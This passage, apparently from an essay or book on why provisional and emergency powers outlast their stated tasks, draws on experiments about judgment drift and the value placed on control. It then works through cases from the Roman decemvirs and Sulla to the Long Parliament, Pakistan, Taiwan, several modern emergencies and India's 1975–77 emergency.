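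The premium grew with the sums at stake and as the interests of principal and agent came closer together. The second result counts against the expectation that a ruler will readily make way for a like-minded successor. Since principals always started with the right to decide, part of the premium may be ordinary reluctance to give up what they already had. That hardly matters for a provisional regime, which also already holds authority. The experiments suggest that b is above zero for most people, but they don't show whether it exceeds c in a real government.

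### How far this carries over to governments

None of the participants in these experiments had power over anyone's liberty. The students only judged whether faces were threatening, and the principals in Zurich controlled a stranger's choice of card for a few minutes. Fehr and colleagues' longest sessions lasted about two and a half hours and paid about 72 francs. Higher stakes could weaken or strengthen these effects, since money reduced the drift in the dot experiment but raised the premium for control.

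A government also differs from a student looking at dots in that it has usually worked to shrink the problem and wants the credit. This gives it a reason to announce success, which may offset some of the drift.

These participants decided alone, whereas most provisional powers belong to cabinets, parties and assemblies. Later experiments with teams suggest that this difference matters a good deal. Teams that reached decisions smoothly put little or no value on the right to decide, but teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. A divided assembly might therefore cling to its powers more than any of its members would alone.

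### Fixing the definition or changing the judge

If an honest judge's definition of a problem drifts, the judge will take longer to declare the problem over. The obvious remedy is to fix the definition in advance with something the judge can check cases against, such as a number or a file of old cases with their original verdicts. A word alone isn't enough, because every student in the dot experiment had the same word throughout, and their judgments still drifted. The feedback experiments suggest that a checkable standard can stop the drift, but also that the judge may then start to miss the few real cases that remain. A law with a strict numerical test for "emergency" could therefore end some emergencies too early.

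Appointing a different judge would probably do little about drift, because the new judge would see the same run of mild cases, but it is the right remedy when the holder values control for its own sake. Many of the Zurich principals kept control even when their own estimates favoured handing it over, so a clearer definition would probably not have changed their minds. In a government, a clear definition would at least let outsiders see that the holder was overstaying, but the holder might ignore or rewrite it. The new judge should also have nothing to lose by ending the power, unlike a review board that dissolves along with the emergency and so has its own authority to protect.

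One could find out which fault an official has by mixing old case files, with the dates removed, into his current work. If he now condemns cases he once let pass, his definition has changed. If he judges them as he did before, agrees that hardly any serious cases are left, and still thinks he should stay, a changed definition doesn't explain why. The test requires the official's cooperation, so it would suit a civil service better than a revolutionary party that keeps widening its definition of the class enemy.

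## Case histories: bodies appointed to write laws

A body appointed to write laws can postpone its own end by not finishing them, even though anyone can see whether the laws exist. If it also governs in the meantime, its members have a reason to delay, because they lose power when they finish.

### The Roman decemvirs

In 451 BC, by Livy's account, the Romans chose ten men, the decemvirs, to write down their laws. They suspended all other magistrates for the year and allowed no appeal from the ten. The first board behaved well. When a corpse was found in a patrician's house, a decemvir named Gaius Julius could have tried the owner on his own authority, but chose to prosecute him before the people. The board also revised its drafts in response to public comment, and the assembly passed ten tables of law.

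People began to say that two tables were still missing. Livy doesn't say that the decemvirs started this talk, and the common people had their own reasons to want a second board. They hated the name of consul, and they thought they could do without tribunes now that one decemvir's decisions could be appealed to another. Leading men who had opposed creating the office now campaigned for it. The first extension therefore came through an election that most Romans wanted.

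The second board, under Appius Claudius, drafted the two tables within its year. Livy remarks that there would be no reason to keep the decemvirs once the assembly passed the tables. But the board called no elections, and when its term ended on 15 May, its members kept their power and its emblems.

In the Senate, the decemvirs' opponents argued that the ten were now private citizens. Lucius Cornelius, the brother of one of the ten, replied that enemies were approaching and that the Senate should settle the question after the wars. In Livy's version, he also wanted Appius to be ready to state whether the voters had elected the board for a year or until the remaining laws passed. Appius was the chief witness because he had held that election, but he also had the most to lose. The Romans had apparently never settled whether the board's term ended on a set date or when the code was finished.

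The board stayed in power after its term expired. Men still enlisted for the wars, and the army mutinied only after two outrages: the murder of a popular veteran, and Appius's ruling that a girl called Verginia was a slave, which led her father to kill her to keep her from Appius. According to *Livy, Periochae 1-5*, an ancient summary of Livy's history, the board would have claimed a third term if not for Appius's lust. The soldiers occupied a hill in Rome. The decemvirs said they would not step down until the laws they had been appointed to draw up were enacted, although with the other magistrates suspended, they were the ones who had to put those laws to a vote. The army then left for the Sacred Hill outside the city, and most of the common people followed. In Livy, angry senators ask the ten whether they mean to "administer justice to walls and roofs".

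Most of the decemvirs gave way when they learned that the rebels' terms did not mention punishing them. According to Livy, Appius expected his enemies to attack him once they had the weapons, but he resigned anyway. He and one colleague later killed themselves in prison, and the other eight went into exile. Livy records that the new consuls had the Twelve Tables engraved and displayed before they left for the wars, so the work that supposedly required the decemvirs was soon finished without them.

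The decemvirs may have been legally entitled to stay in office past their term. The nineteenth-century historian Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, calls the unfinished laws a pretext, but he adds that no fixed term could legally bind an extraordinary office created to revise the constitution. Vervaet (2018), in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, draws on work by Ugo Coli that extends this principle to every Roman office created for a task. On Coli's view, a consul's power lapsed automatically at the end of the year, but a dictator remained in office until he formally abdicated, even after his six months were up. If Coli is right, Rossiter was wrong to think that a dictator's power lapsed at the end of his term, and offices created for a task always continued by default.

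Historians disagree about how much of this happened. Mommsen doubted that the common people would take up arms against the decemvirate and bring back patrician consuls, because the decemvirate had given them a code of law and access to the highest office. He thought that the nobles had pushed the board out, and that the people then armed themselves to protect their gains. Gary Forsythe, in *A Critical History of Early Rome* (2005), rejects the second board as a copy of the Thirty Tyrants of Athens. T. J. Cornell accepts that later writers embroidered the story, but notes that the tradition of two boards was already circulating by the mid-second century BC. Meunier, in *The Decemvirate and the Second Secession of the Plebs*, likewise sees a presumably authentic memory reshaped by centuries of retelling. The speeches and motives in the story are therefore weak evidence.

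If Forsythe is right, though, the original case, the Thirty at Athens, is nearly as useful as the copy. The Athenians chose the Thirty in 404 BC to frame a constitution. Xenophon, a contemporary, writes in *Hellenica* that the Thirty "continually delayed" doing so while they filled the offices as they liked and put their enemies on trial. According to *Aristotle on the Thirty*, armed exiles captured the port of Piraeus, and a Spartan king restored the democracy in 403.

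Machiavelli had just argued that power freely granted by the people does no harm, so he had to explain why the decemvirs abused their power. He answers in *Why the creation of the Decemvirate in Rome*, chapter 35 of the first book of the *Discourses*, that the people must also grant power with proper limits and for a reasonable term. A dictator could not make new laws, and the Senate, consuls and tribunes kept their authority while he held office. The Romans let the Ten make laws, removed the consuls and tribunes to make way for them, and abolished appeals. Machiavelli counts a year or more as a long term. But the kings of Sparta and the doges of Venice held office for far longer without doing such damage, because other institutions checked them, so the checks seem to matter more to him than the length of the term.

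Machiavelli also drops a safeguard he had named in his chapter on dictators, an uncorrupted people. Here he writes that absolute power corrupts a people in no time, and that its holder gains partisans even if he starts out poor and friendless. The weak point in his diagnosis is the first board, which had the same powers and the same lack of rivals yet governed fairly for a year. He allows for this by saying that unchecked power turns out well or badly depending on the men who hold it. His theory therefore describes a risk but cannot be used to predict which board would overstay.

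### Sulla

In 82 BC, having just won a civil war, Sulla set out the terms of his own appointment in a letter to the official in charge of elections. The Greek historian Appian summarises the letter in a passage that White translates in *Übersetzung Sullas Herrschaft in Rom*. Sulla advised the Romans to appoint a dictator for no definite time, until Rome, Italy and the whole government stood on a firm foundation, and added that he could be useful in that role himself. Mommsen pointed out that the resulting office resembled that of the decemvirs more than the old dictatorship. Sulla could make law by decree and kill any citizen without appeal. Vervaet notes that he could legally have extended his term for life.

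Sulla resigned instead, but historians disagree about when. Their proposed dates range from the middle of 81 BC to the summer of 79, so his dictatorship lasted somewhere between about six months and two and a half years. Those who favour an early date rely on a speech from 80 in which Cicero describes one-man rule in the past tense. Vervaet argues for early 79, partly because Cicero later boasted that he had given that speech against Sulla's domination.

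On Vervaet's reading, Sulla gave up power in stages. He let the Romans elect consuls for 81 but overshadowed them while he passed his laws, and then apparently invited the ordinary authorities to resume their roles. In 80 he governed as one of the two consuls, keeping the dictatorship in reserve. He turned down another consulship for 79, waited until his successors had taken over, and then abdicated. He could therefore see whether the restored government worked while he still had the power to intervene.

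Appian found it almost incredible that Sulla would run such dangers to win supreme power and then give it up freely. In the version in CHLT's *Sulla's Abdication*, Sulla offers to account for his actions to anyone who asks, sends away his guards and walks about the Forum with a few friends. Appian concludes that Sulla was tired of war, power and the city, and loved the countryside.

A simpler explanation for Sulla's resignation is that he thought he had finished his task. The law that appointed him implied a duty to resign once he had restored the state, and Vervaet believes Sulla always meant to honour it. Jérôme Carcopino proposed in 1931 that Sulla wanted to be a monarch and that a coalition of his own supporters, led by Pompey, forced him out after the elections of 79 BC. Ronald Syme attacked this theory for taking liberties with the sources. If Vervaet's chronology is right, the theory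 also fails because Sulla had resigned well before those elections.

Sulla's protection after leaving office may matter more than his state of mind. Appian reports that about 120,000 of Sulla's veterans lived around Italy on land and money he had given them. Another 10,000 men in Rome, whom he had freed from slavery to his victims, bore his family name, and his associates depended on his safety for their own impunity. Sulla had little to fear from leaving. He had used a private army to remove the punishment that, under the stopping rule, makes a ruler cling to office.

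Sulla's resignation does little to weaken the claim that officeholders who decide when their own task is done tend to stay too long, since few rulers can arrange so safe a retirement. He may even have left too early by his own standard. Appian reports that new civil strife began directly after he retired, and in 70 BC the consuls Pompey and Crassus restored the powers he had taken from the tribunes.

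Antony, Octavian and Lepidus revived half of Sulla's title in 43 BC when they became a board of three "for settling the state". Their commission was due to expire after five years. When it did, they took another five, and nobody was strong enough to refuse them.

### The Long Parliament

Charles I called a parliament in November 1640 because he needed money to deal with a Scottish army in the north of England. He had ruled for eleven years without a parliament, then dissolved the next one after three weeks. The new parliament had to borrow to pay the armies, and lenders hesitated to lend to a body the king could dissolve overnight. In May 1641, with angry crowds in the streets, Charles accepted an Act under which only another Act of Parliament could dissolve, suspend or adjourn the sitting parliament.

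The Act thus dealt with a real danger that Parliament would be dissolved too early. Its preamble lists the business that a sudden dissolution might interrupt: punishing offenders, redressing grievances, making peace with Scotland and securing repayment of the loans. If Parliament's term had depended on finishing this business, it might have been close to ending by the end of that summer, when Parliament had made the peace and abolished the most hated royal courts and taxes. But the preamble only gives reasons for the Act. The operative clause mentions no task and bars dissolution without Parliament's own consent.

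Civil war followed in 1642. The army purged the House of Commons in December 1648, and the remaining members, known as the Rump, put the king on trial. They then abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords, the other two parties whose consent the Act required. In 1649 the Rump promised to dissolve itself as soon as the people's safety allowed, but only the Rump would judge when that was. In 1650 a committee suggested that sitting members keep their seats and voters fill only the empty ones. In November 1651, under pressure from Oliver Cromwell and the army, the House agreed by a majority of two to set a date for its dissolution, and then chose one three years away.

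By April 1653 the Rump was working on a bill for a new parliament that would have met sooner than planned. On the 20th Cromwell brought musketeers into the chamber, cleared it and took the bill away. No copy of the bill survives. Cromwell's side said that the members had been trying to stay in power, and historians long believed it. Blair Worden, in *The Rump Parliament* (1974), argued that the bill provided for general elections and that Cromwell feared who would win them, which would mean that he overthrew the Rump when it was about to give up power.

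That afternoon John Bradshaw, who had presided at the king's trial, told Cromwell that no power but Parliament itself could dissolve it. Bradshaw turned out to be right, though it took seven years. After Cromwell's death the army brought the Rump back in May 1659, threw it out in October and restored it in December. General George Monck then marched to London and let back in the members whom the army had purged in 1648. In March 1660 this fuller house passed an Act dissolving itself, more than nineteen years after it first met. The king had not assented, so the next parliament passed another Act declaring the old one dissolved.

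The Rump's members had good reason to fear a free election. The parliament that voters chose in 1660 recalled Charles II, and before the end of the year his government had executed several of them for killing his father. Some of their delay may have been love of office, but even members who didn't care about power could see that a free election might restore the monarchy and endanger their lives.

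### Pakistan's first Constituent Assembly

The British statute that created Pakistan in 1947 gave the country's Constituent Assembly the job of writing a constitution and made it the national legislature in the meantime. The statute set no time limit. Finishing the constitution would mean elections that many members could expect to lose.

Pakistan's first Constituent Assembly spent seven years on a constitution, partly because members wanted to keep their seats. They also had to divide power between East Bengal, which held more than half the population, and the western provinces, which held most of the army and civil service, and they disagreed about the place of Islam in the state. Meanwhile, their mandate weakened. Most of them had been chosen by provincial legislators elected before the country existed, and in March 1954 a provincial election in East Bengal left the ruling Muslim League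 with almost no seats in the legislature there.

In September 1954 Pakistan's Constituent Assembly approved the main principles of a constitution, and the prime minister promised the finished text by 25 December. The Assembly also stripped the governor-general, Ghulam Muhammad, of his power to dismiss governments, which he had used the year before. On 24 October he proclaimed an emergency and declared that the Assembly had lost the people's confidence and could no longer function. Police kept the members out of the building.

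His stated reason had some force after the election in East Bengal. But he waited seven months after that election, and acted about a month after the Assembly cut his powers. He was not a member of the Assembly, so he judged it from outside, but he had his own interest in ending it.

The Assembly's president, Tamizuddin Khan, sued, and the Chief Court of Sind ruled in his favour in February 1955. The Federal Court reversed that ruling in March by four votes to one, without deciding whether the dissolution was lawful. It held that the law under which Khan had sued was invalid because the governor-general had never assented to it. The Assembly had treated its constitutional laws as needing no assent, so the judgment cast doubt on dozens of other statutes.

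Ghulam Muhammad tried to validate the doubtful statutes by decree, but in April the court told him that he could not make constitutional law on his own. He then asked for its opinion, and in May the judges advised that he had been entitled to dissolve the assembly because it had produced no constitution in seven years and had in effect become a perpetual legislature. On grounds of necessity, they also let him keep the statutes in force temporarily, provided that a new assembly met to decide whether to keep them. Provincial legislators elected the new assembly, which completed a constitution in 1956. In October 1958 the president abrogated that constitution and imposed martial law with the army's support.

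The court's requirement of a new assembly was valuable because the governor-general might otherwise have kept ruling without one. But he had already won by the time the judges ruled. An order to reopen the old Assembly would have worked only if the officials who had closed it obeyed.

### Does only force end them?

| Body | Ending condition | Judge | Default | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
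| Decemvirs (as Livy tells it) | A year's term or a finished code, in dispute | The board | Continues | Just over two years | Army and people left the city; the board resigned |
| Sulla | The state on a "firm foundation" | Sulla | Continues | About six months to two and a half years | He resigned |
| Long Parliament | An Act for its own dissolution | Parliament, with the king while there was one | Continues | Over nineteen years, six of them in abeyance | Soldiers expelled it; it returned and voted to dissolve |
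| Pakistan's Assembly | None stated; a constitution implied | The Assembly | Continues | Seven years | The governor-general dissolved it; a court approved |

These cases might suggest that force ends power that no rule can end. In all four, the power continued if nobody acted, and in three, soldiers or police helped end it. Sulla is the exception, but even he could step down safely because of his veterans.

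The Long Parliament fits this pattern less well than it seems to. Cromwell's musketeers emptied the chamber but could not remove Parliament's legal claim, so later officers who needed a lawful government twice went back to the Rump. Parliament finally dissolved itself by a vote that Monck's army made possible but could not replace.

The timing of force also fits poorly with the idea that it is a crude remedy for bodies that stay in office after their task is done. The decemvirs come closest to fitting, but the army seems to have cared more about their crimes than about how long they had stayed. Cromwell expelled the Rump while it was passing a bill for its successor, and Ghulam Muhammad dissolved Pakistan's Constituent Assembly two months before the promised constitution. Both men had soldiers behind them and reason to dislike what the body was about to do. The aftermath depended on whether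 there were earlier offices to restore. The Romans restored their consuls and tribunes, whereas Cromwell was Lord Protector within eight months and Pakistan was under martial law within four years.

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often such bodies overstay. The British statute that made Pakistan's Constituent Assembly a legislature, with no time limit, did the same for India's. India's assembly adopted a constitution in November 1949, less than three years after it first met, and then served as a provisional parliament until the elections of 1951–52. India's dominant party was popular and expected to win those elections, while Pakistan's had good reason to fear an election. What a body stands to lose by finishing may therefore explain more than the lack of a deadline. Later drafters, as in South Africa and Nepal, have still tried deadlines backed by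 courts. A simpler precaution would be to let one body write the constitution and another govern, so that the drafters have less to lose by completing it.

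## Case histories: emergencies that the government itself declares over

When a government holds emergency powers until a danger has passed, somebody has to assess the danger, because no finished document shows that the task is done. The government itself usually makes that assessment.

### Taiwan's long rebellion

In early 1948 the Chinese Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang, was losing a civil war to the Communists. It had governed China for two decades as the self-appointed tutor of the Chinese people, and had only just brought a constitution into force. On 18 April the National Assembly, which elected the president and could amend the constitution, adopted Temporary Provisions for the "Period of Communist Rebellion". According to *Zu Taiwans neuer Wiedervereinigungspolitik* (Nieh 1991), the Provisions suspended important parts of the constitution and let the president issue emergency decrees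 with practically no parliamentary control. The Assembly meant them to last about three years. In 1954, after the Nationalists had lost the mainland and retreated to Taiwan, it extended them indefinitely.

The National Assembly's *Temporary Provisions Effective During the Period of the Communist Rebellion* (1948), as last amended in 1972, left it to the president to declare the period over and to the Assembly to repeal the Provisions. They did not define the end of the rebellion, but they provided for elections on the mainland "one by one, as each area is recovered", so the drafters evidently had victory in mind.

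President Chiang Kai-shek had a personal interest in whether the rebellion was declared over. The constitution limited him to two terms, but in 1960 the Assembly lifted that limit for as long as the rebellion lasted. An article from the time, carried by Taiwan Today, argued that the wartime emergency required him to serve a third term because his services were "indispensable". He died in office in 1975, during his fifth term.

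The members of the Assembly had an even more direct interest. Under the constitution they served for six years, and according to Taiwan Today, all of China should have elected their successors in 1953. But to avoid a gap between Assemblies, the drafters had also provided in Article 28 that each Assembly's term ended on the day the next one convened. With the mainland lost, no new Assembly could convene, so the old one stayed in office.

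The other two elected bodies, the Legislative Yuan (which passed laws) and the Control Yuan (which supervised officials), had no such clause. The legislators' three-year term ran out in 1951, and the president and the legislators agreed three times to extend it by a year. In January 1954, with the Control Yuan's term also about to expire, the cabinet asked the Grand Justices, Taiwan's constitutional court, for a ruling. In the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 31* (1954), the justices held that a "severe calamity" had made elections impossible in practice, so members of both bodies would keep their powers until voters could lawfully elect their successors. The justices set no end date and named no one to check periodically whether elections had become possible.

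The Assembly elected the president, only the president could declare the rebellion over, and the emergency kept both the president and the Assembly's members in office. From 1969 the government added some members elected in Taiwan, but they remained a small minority. By 1990 most Assembly members were over 80, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Taiwan President Reelected Easily*.

### From martial law to a retirement date

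Taiwan had also been under martial law since 1949, and Chiang's son, President Chiang Ching-kuo, lifted it in July 1987. A government spokesman quoted in Taiwan Review's *Emergency Decree Lifted* (1987) said that the Communist threat had "not diminished" and that the country was still in a period of mobilisation against the rebellion. He said that only the government's ability to deal with crises democratically had changed. Many scholars quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Martial Law in Taiwan to End Tonight* instead credited pressure from dissidents, who had been demonstrating in the streets.

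Chiang died in January 1988, and his vice-president, Lee Teng-hui, succeeded him. Lee needed the old Assembly's votes to win a full term in March 1990, and he nearly faced a contest. Nieh (1990) reports in *Taiwan* that a rival faction of the party tried to get Assembly members to nominate two other candidates. The elderly majority sympathised with one of them, another son of Chiang Kai-shek. Lee promised to share power within the party, and the two men withdrew.

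Shortly before the vote, the members tried to double their pay, increase their powers and extend their terms indefinitely, according to Taiwan Review's *Lively Debate On Key Issues* (1990). Thousands of students occupied a square in central Taipei in protest. Their demands, listed in the Taipei Times' *March 12 to March 18* (2018), included the dissolution of the Assembly, direct presidential elections and an end to the Provisions. The members withdrew the pay claim and postponed the other proposals. On 21 March they elected Lee with 96 percent of the vote, and that evening he met about fifty student representatives and promised reform. He had no power to dissolve the Assembly, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database.

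Three months later, the Grand Justices ruled that the long-serving members could not stay in office indefinitely. The Legislative Yuan had raised the question while working on the budget. The Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 261* (1990) held that neither the Justices' own 1954 ruling, nor Article 28, nor the Provisions had ever allowed indefinite terms. Members who had never faced re-election had to stop work by 31 December 1991, and those who were incapable or seldom attended had to leave at once. The government was to organise new elections in Taiwan, with some seats for representatives of the whole nation.

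The justices separated the members' seats from the emergency without finding that the rebellion was over, or even that the threat had shrunk. Until then, a member who voted to repeal the Provisions would have been helping to abolish his own job. Afterwards he was due to lose it at the end of 1991 however he voted, so he had much less reason to keep the emergency going. In terms of the stopping rule, the justices had reduced b before anyone asked the Assembly to stop. A 1989 law that offered generous payments to members who retired had already had a similar effect.

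Lawyers and scholars disagree about how much credit the justices deserve. Many Taiwanese lawyers regard the ruling as a turning point, and the American scholar Tom Ginsburg thought democratisation would probably have stalled without it. Wang and Sung (2021), in *Reexamining the Role of the Constitutional Court in Taiwan's Democratization*, argue that the court was closer to a bystander. The Nationalists had appointed all fifteen justices in 1985, and fourteen belonged to the party. The deadline largely matched the party's plan for retiring the members. One justice later recalled that the court had first considered giving them two years, then settled on eighteen months because the opposition wanted no more than one year. Some critics complained the ruling in effect guaranteed the members their seats until the end of 1991, and Wang and Sung say conservatives used it as an excuse for delay.

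The ruling could also have failed. Old members of the Control Yuan tried to impeach the thirteen justices who had supported it. One of those justices recalled that the head of the judiciary responded by letting the members and their staff read the files but not take them away, and that the staff dawdled until the members had to retire. Nieh reports that some members of the Assembly planned to undo the ruling by amending the constitution, which the Assembly had the power to do.

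Lee's party therefore gave the old Assembly as little to do as possible. In April 1991 the Assembly met to repeal the Provisions, which it did on 22 April, and to make the election of a new Assembly lawful. The new Assembly would carry out the larger reform because, as Taiwan Today explained, the public would have strongly opposed letting the old members rewrite the constitution. On 30 April Lee declared that the period of rebellion would end the next day.

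### Why 1991?

The Nationalists never suppressed the rebellion, and the rebels had held Beijing since 1949. Beijing's threat to Taiwan hardly changed between 1987, when the government said that it had not diminished, and 1991. In 1990 people were still asking what would follow if Taiwan repealed the Provisions while Beijing refused to renounce force, according to Taiwan Today. Lee ended the period anyway in 1991 and expressed the hope that the Communists would renounce force too, but they didn't. He was still regretting their refusal five years later, in the Office of the President's *President Lee Meets with Foreign Scholars* (1996).

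Some facts had changed, but most had changed much earlier. In 1979 Beijing stopped shelling the islands that Taiwan held off the mainland coast, reduced its troops opposite them and proposed talks. Taipei replied with "three noes": no contact, no negotiation and no compromise. It allowed indirect trade with the mainland in the mid-1980s and travel in 1987, largely because it could no longer stop either. Indirect trade had reached $4.4 billion a year by 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan's New Openness Toward China Raises Hope for Political Reform at Home* (1991). By then Taiwanese businessmen were also investing in the mainland, whose government Taiwan's law described as a rebel organisation. The claim that a rebellion was under way had been hard to take seriously for years, and this investment made it harder.

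The rulers' interests changed much closer to the date. The old Assembly had become a danger to Lee because his rivals could use it to bypass the party. Lee was born in Taiwan, like most of the voters, while the old members held seats for mainland provinces that few of those voters had ever seen. The protests had shown that keeping these members would be politically damaging. Like India's constitution-makers and unlike Pakistan's, the Nationalists could also expect to survive an election, and in December 1991 they won about 71 percent of the vote for the new Assembly.

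Lee gave up the aim of retaking the mainland by force, recognised the government there as a "political entity", and made peaceful unification the goal instead. He did not claim to have suppressed the Communist rebellion. The Nationalists ended their provisional regime by dropping its task, which they could have done at any time since the 1950s.

The amended constitution kept some special presidential powers and security measures that the Assembly had first created for the mobilisation. On the first day after the mobilisation period ended, police blocked a small opposition march, and the opposition leader Huang Hsin-chieh told reporters that he could not tell whether the mobilisation had ended or was just beginning. A week later, investigators arrested four young people on suspicion of rebellion, this time for supporting Taiwanese independence.

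### Four emergencies and their changing reasons

In Egypt, Israel, Hungary and El Salvador, a parliament has had to approve the emergency, and usually to renew it at fixed intervals.

| Country | In force | Who votes on renewal | Renewals | First reason | Later reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1981–2012 and 2017–21 | Parliament, dominated by the president's supporters | About a dozen, then every three months | President Sadat's assassination | Terrorism, drugs, "thuggery", church bombings |
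| Israel | Since May 1948; still in force in 2025 | The Knesset, where the government normally has a majority | About thirty since 1996 | Invasion by neighbouring states | Continuing threats, and laws that depend on the emergency |
| Hungary | Most of the time since March 2020; extended in 2025 to May 2026 | Parliament, where the government had two thirds of the seats | Several for Covid, then about every six months | Covid | War in Ukraine |
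| El Salvador | Since March 2022; still in force at the end of 2025 | The Legislative Assembly, dominated by the president's party | More than forty by the end of 2025 | 87 killings in three days | Catching the remaining gang members |

Egypt had an earlier emergency, which began with the war of 1967. President Sadat ended it in 1980, after making peace with Israel. When Islamist soldiers assassinated him in October 1981, the authorities immediately reimposed the emergency. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept it throughout his thirty years in power. It let the police detain people without charge and let the state try civilians in special courts.

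Mubarak's government had a serious argument for Egypt's state of emergency in the 1990s, when armed Islamists killed hundreds of people, including 58 foreign tourists at Luxor in 1997. By 2005 the insurgency was largely over, and Mubarak promised during his election campaign to replace the emergency with a law against terrorism. Parliament renewed the emergency in 2006 and again in 2008, and the government explained that the new law was not ready. The government was responsible for drafting that law, much as the decemvirs were responsible for their missing tables. In 2010 it renewed the emergency again and promised to use it only against terrorism and drug trafficking. The generals who took over from Mubarak in 2011 let it lapse in May 2012.

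To prevent a repetition, Egypt's 2014 constitution limits an emergency to three months and allows one three-month extension, which needs a two-thirds vote in parliament. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared an emergency in April 2017, after bombers killed more than forty people at two churches. Whenever the six months ran out, he waited briefly and declared a new one. He did this until October 2021, when he announced that Egypt was stable enough to no longer need one. Within days, parliament had written some of the emergency powers into permanent law.

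In March 2020 Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" because of Covid, and parliament let it rule by decree with no expiry date. Opponents warned that the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, would never give the power back. Parliament ended the state of danger in June at the government's own request, but it also passed a law that made it easier to govern by decree in a health crisis. The government declared a state of danger again in November, during the second wave.

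By the spring of 2022 the pandemic was fading, and Hungary's constitution did not recognise a war abroad as grounds for a state of danger. Parliament amended it on 24 May to cover war or humanitarian disaster in a neighbouring country. The government declared a new state of danger over the war in Ukraine the same day, about a week before the Covid one was due to end. It could cite a real war on its border, hundreds of thousands of refugees and soaring energy prices. Yet it soon used its decrees to impose special taxes on banks, airlines and other companies. Its two-thirds majority could easily have passed these as ordinary laws, but decrees were quicker and avoided debate. The extension to May 2026 ran past the general election due that April, leaving the next parliament to decide what followed.

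Israel declared a state of emergency five days after its founding, while its neighbours' armies were invading. The emergency continued without renewal until the 1990s, when a new Basic Law required the Knesset to vote on it at least once a year. The threats to Israel have been real throughout. It has fought several more wars, and the Hamas attack of October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in a day.

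Besides the threat, the need to replace laws that depended on the emergency became a reason for renewing it. Over the decades the Knesset had passed laws that were valid only during a state of emergency. Some dealt with detention without trial, but others let ministers regulate ordinary goods and services. Ending the emergency would have removed the legal basis for all of them at once. In 2012 Israel's Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that civil rights lawyers had brought in 1999, accepting that the government was making progress in replacing these laws.

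Israel also differs from the other cases because the emergency does not keep anyone in office. Governments have lost elections under it and left, and their successors have renewed it, so a ruler's wish to stay in office can't explain the renewals. Each new government inherits some useful powers and many laws that need fixing before the emergency can end, and it would get little credit for fixing them.

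El Salvador's constitution limits a state of exception to thirty days, after which the Legislative Assembly must vote again. The first vote came in March 2022, after gangs had killed 87 people in three days. The government suspended rights such as prompt access to a lawyer, and by the end of 2025 the police and army had detained around 90,000 people.

Judged by results, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador has the strongest case of the four for renewal. Gangs had extorted money from much of the country for decades, and in 2015 there were more than 100 murders per 100,000 people. Murders were already falling before 2022, but by the government's count they fell from more than 1,100 in 2021 to 114 in 2024. That count leaves out some deaths, including those of suspects shot by police. Few people doubt that the streets became much safer, and voters re-elected Bukele in 2024 with about 85 percent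 of the vote. The constitution banned consecutive terms, but judges appointed by his allies had set the ban aside.

Once murders had become rare, the task changed, and officials said the emergency would last until they had caught the last gang members. This target can keep moving indefinitely, since nobody has a complete list of members and the police decide whom to count as one. Bukele said in 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. The low murder rate doesn't show that the task is done either, since the gangs, like the revolt in the stopping rule, may only have gone into hiding.

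In all four countries, the body that voted on renewal either depended on the executive or had a majority that supported it, so having to renew the powers seldom put them at risk. But the government had to give reasons, so we can see how those reasons changed. A new reason isn't always a pretext, because a country can have two emergencies in a row, as when Russia invaded Ukraine while the pandemic was fading. The pattern in Egypt is more suspicious, where the government kept announcing that it would soon need the powers less.

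### India, 1975–77

Indira Gandhi's emergency in India is the best evidence that rulers who decide when their own emergency ends don't always stay in power. On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found her guilty of breaking election rules, cancelled her seat in parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. The opposition called for mass protests and urged the police not to obey illegal orders. On the night of 25 June the president proclaimed an emergency on her advice, citing "internal disturbance". She told her cabinet the next morning.

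Her government argued that strikes, protests and calls for disobedience threatened to make the country ungovernable. There had been serious unrest, including a railway strike in 1974 and the assassination of a cabinet minister in January 1975. But an emergency was already in force from the 1971 war with Pakistan, and the new one came less than two weeks after the court's judgment.

The authorities detained more than 100,000 people without trial and censored the press. Parliament approved the emergency while many opposition members were in prison, and changed the election law so that Gandhi could keep her seat. The proclamation needed no renewal, because the constitution then let an approved emergency continue until the government revoked it. Parliament also twice postponed the general election due in early 1976, by a year each time.

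Gandhi could therefore have waited until 1978, and perhaps longer. Instead she announced on 18 January 1977 that India would vote in March. She released most of the political prisoners and relaxed censorship. Her Congress party fell from 352 seats to 154, and she lost her own seat. Her cabinet revoked the emergency on 21 March, and she resigned the next day.

Historians have explained her decision in several ways. The simplest is that she expected to win. Inflation had come down, harvests had been good, her opponents were divided and only just out of prison, and intelligence officers reportedly told her that she would keep her majority. If so, her censorship may have misled her, since newspapers could not report how much people hated the slum clearances and the sterilisation campaign that her son Sanjay promoted. Another explanation is that she was uncomfortable as a dictator. She was the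 daughter of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister and a committed democrat, and criticism from old friends abroad hurt her. A less flattering explanation is that she wanted an elected mandate to secure her position and her son's before the economy got worse.

The timing fits the first and third explanations better. She kept the emergency in force through the campaign instead of first declaring the disturbance over, and her cabinet ended it only after she had lost, which also prevented her opponents from inheriting it. But a belief that she would win explains only why she called the vote, not why she accepted the result. She left office despite having good reason to fear doing so, since the new government set up an inquiry into the emergency and had her arrested before the end of the year. Perhaps she respected the voters' verdict, or doubted that the army and her party would support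 her if she defied it. She won another election and was prime minister again by January 1980.

The government that replaced Indira Gandhi's changed India's emergency rules in the Forty-fourth Amendment of 1978. The amendment replaced "internal disturbance" as a ground for declaring an emergency with "armed rebellion", which is easier for outsiders to recognise. The cabinet must now give its advice in writing. Parliament has to approve an emergency within a month, by two thirds of those voting and a majority of all members. The emergency lapses after six months unless parliament renews it by the same margin. A simple majority of the lower house can end an emergency early, and a tenth of its members can force a special sitting to vote on it.

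The amendment reversed the default, making an emergency harder to continue than to end. No Indian government proclaimed another national emergency in the decades that followed, although the country fought a border war with Pakistan in 1999 and suffered major terrorist attacks. The threshold protects the country only while the government lacks the votes to meet it alone. In Hungary, Orbán's party held two thirds of the seats and could have met the same threshold at every renewal.

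## Case histories: revolutions and political tutelage

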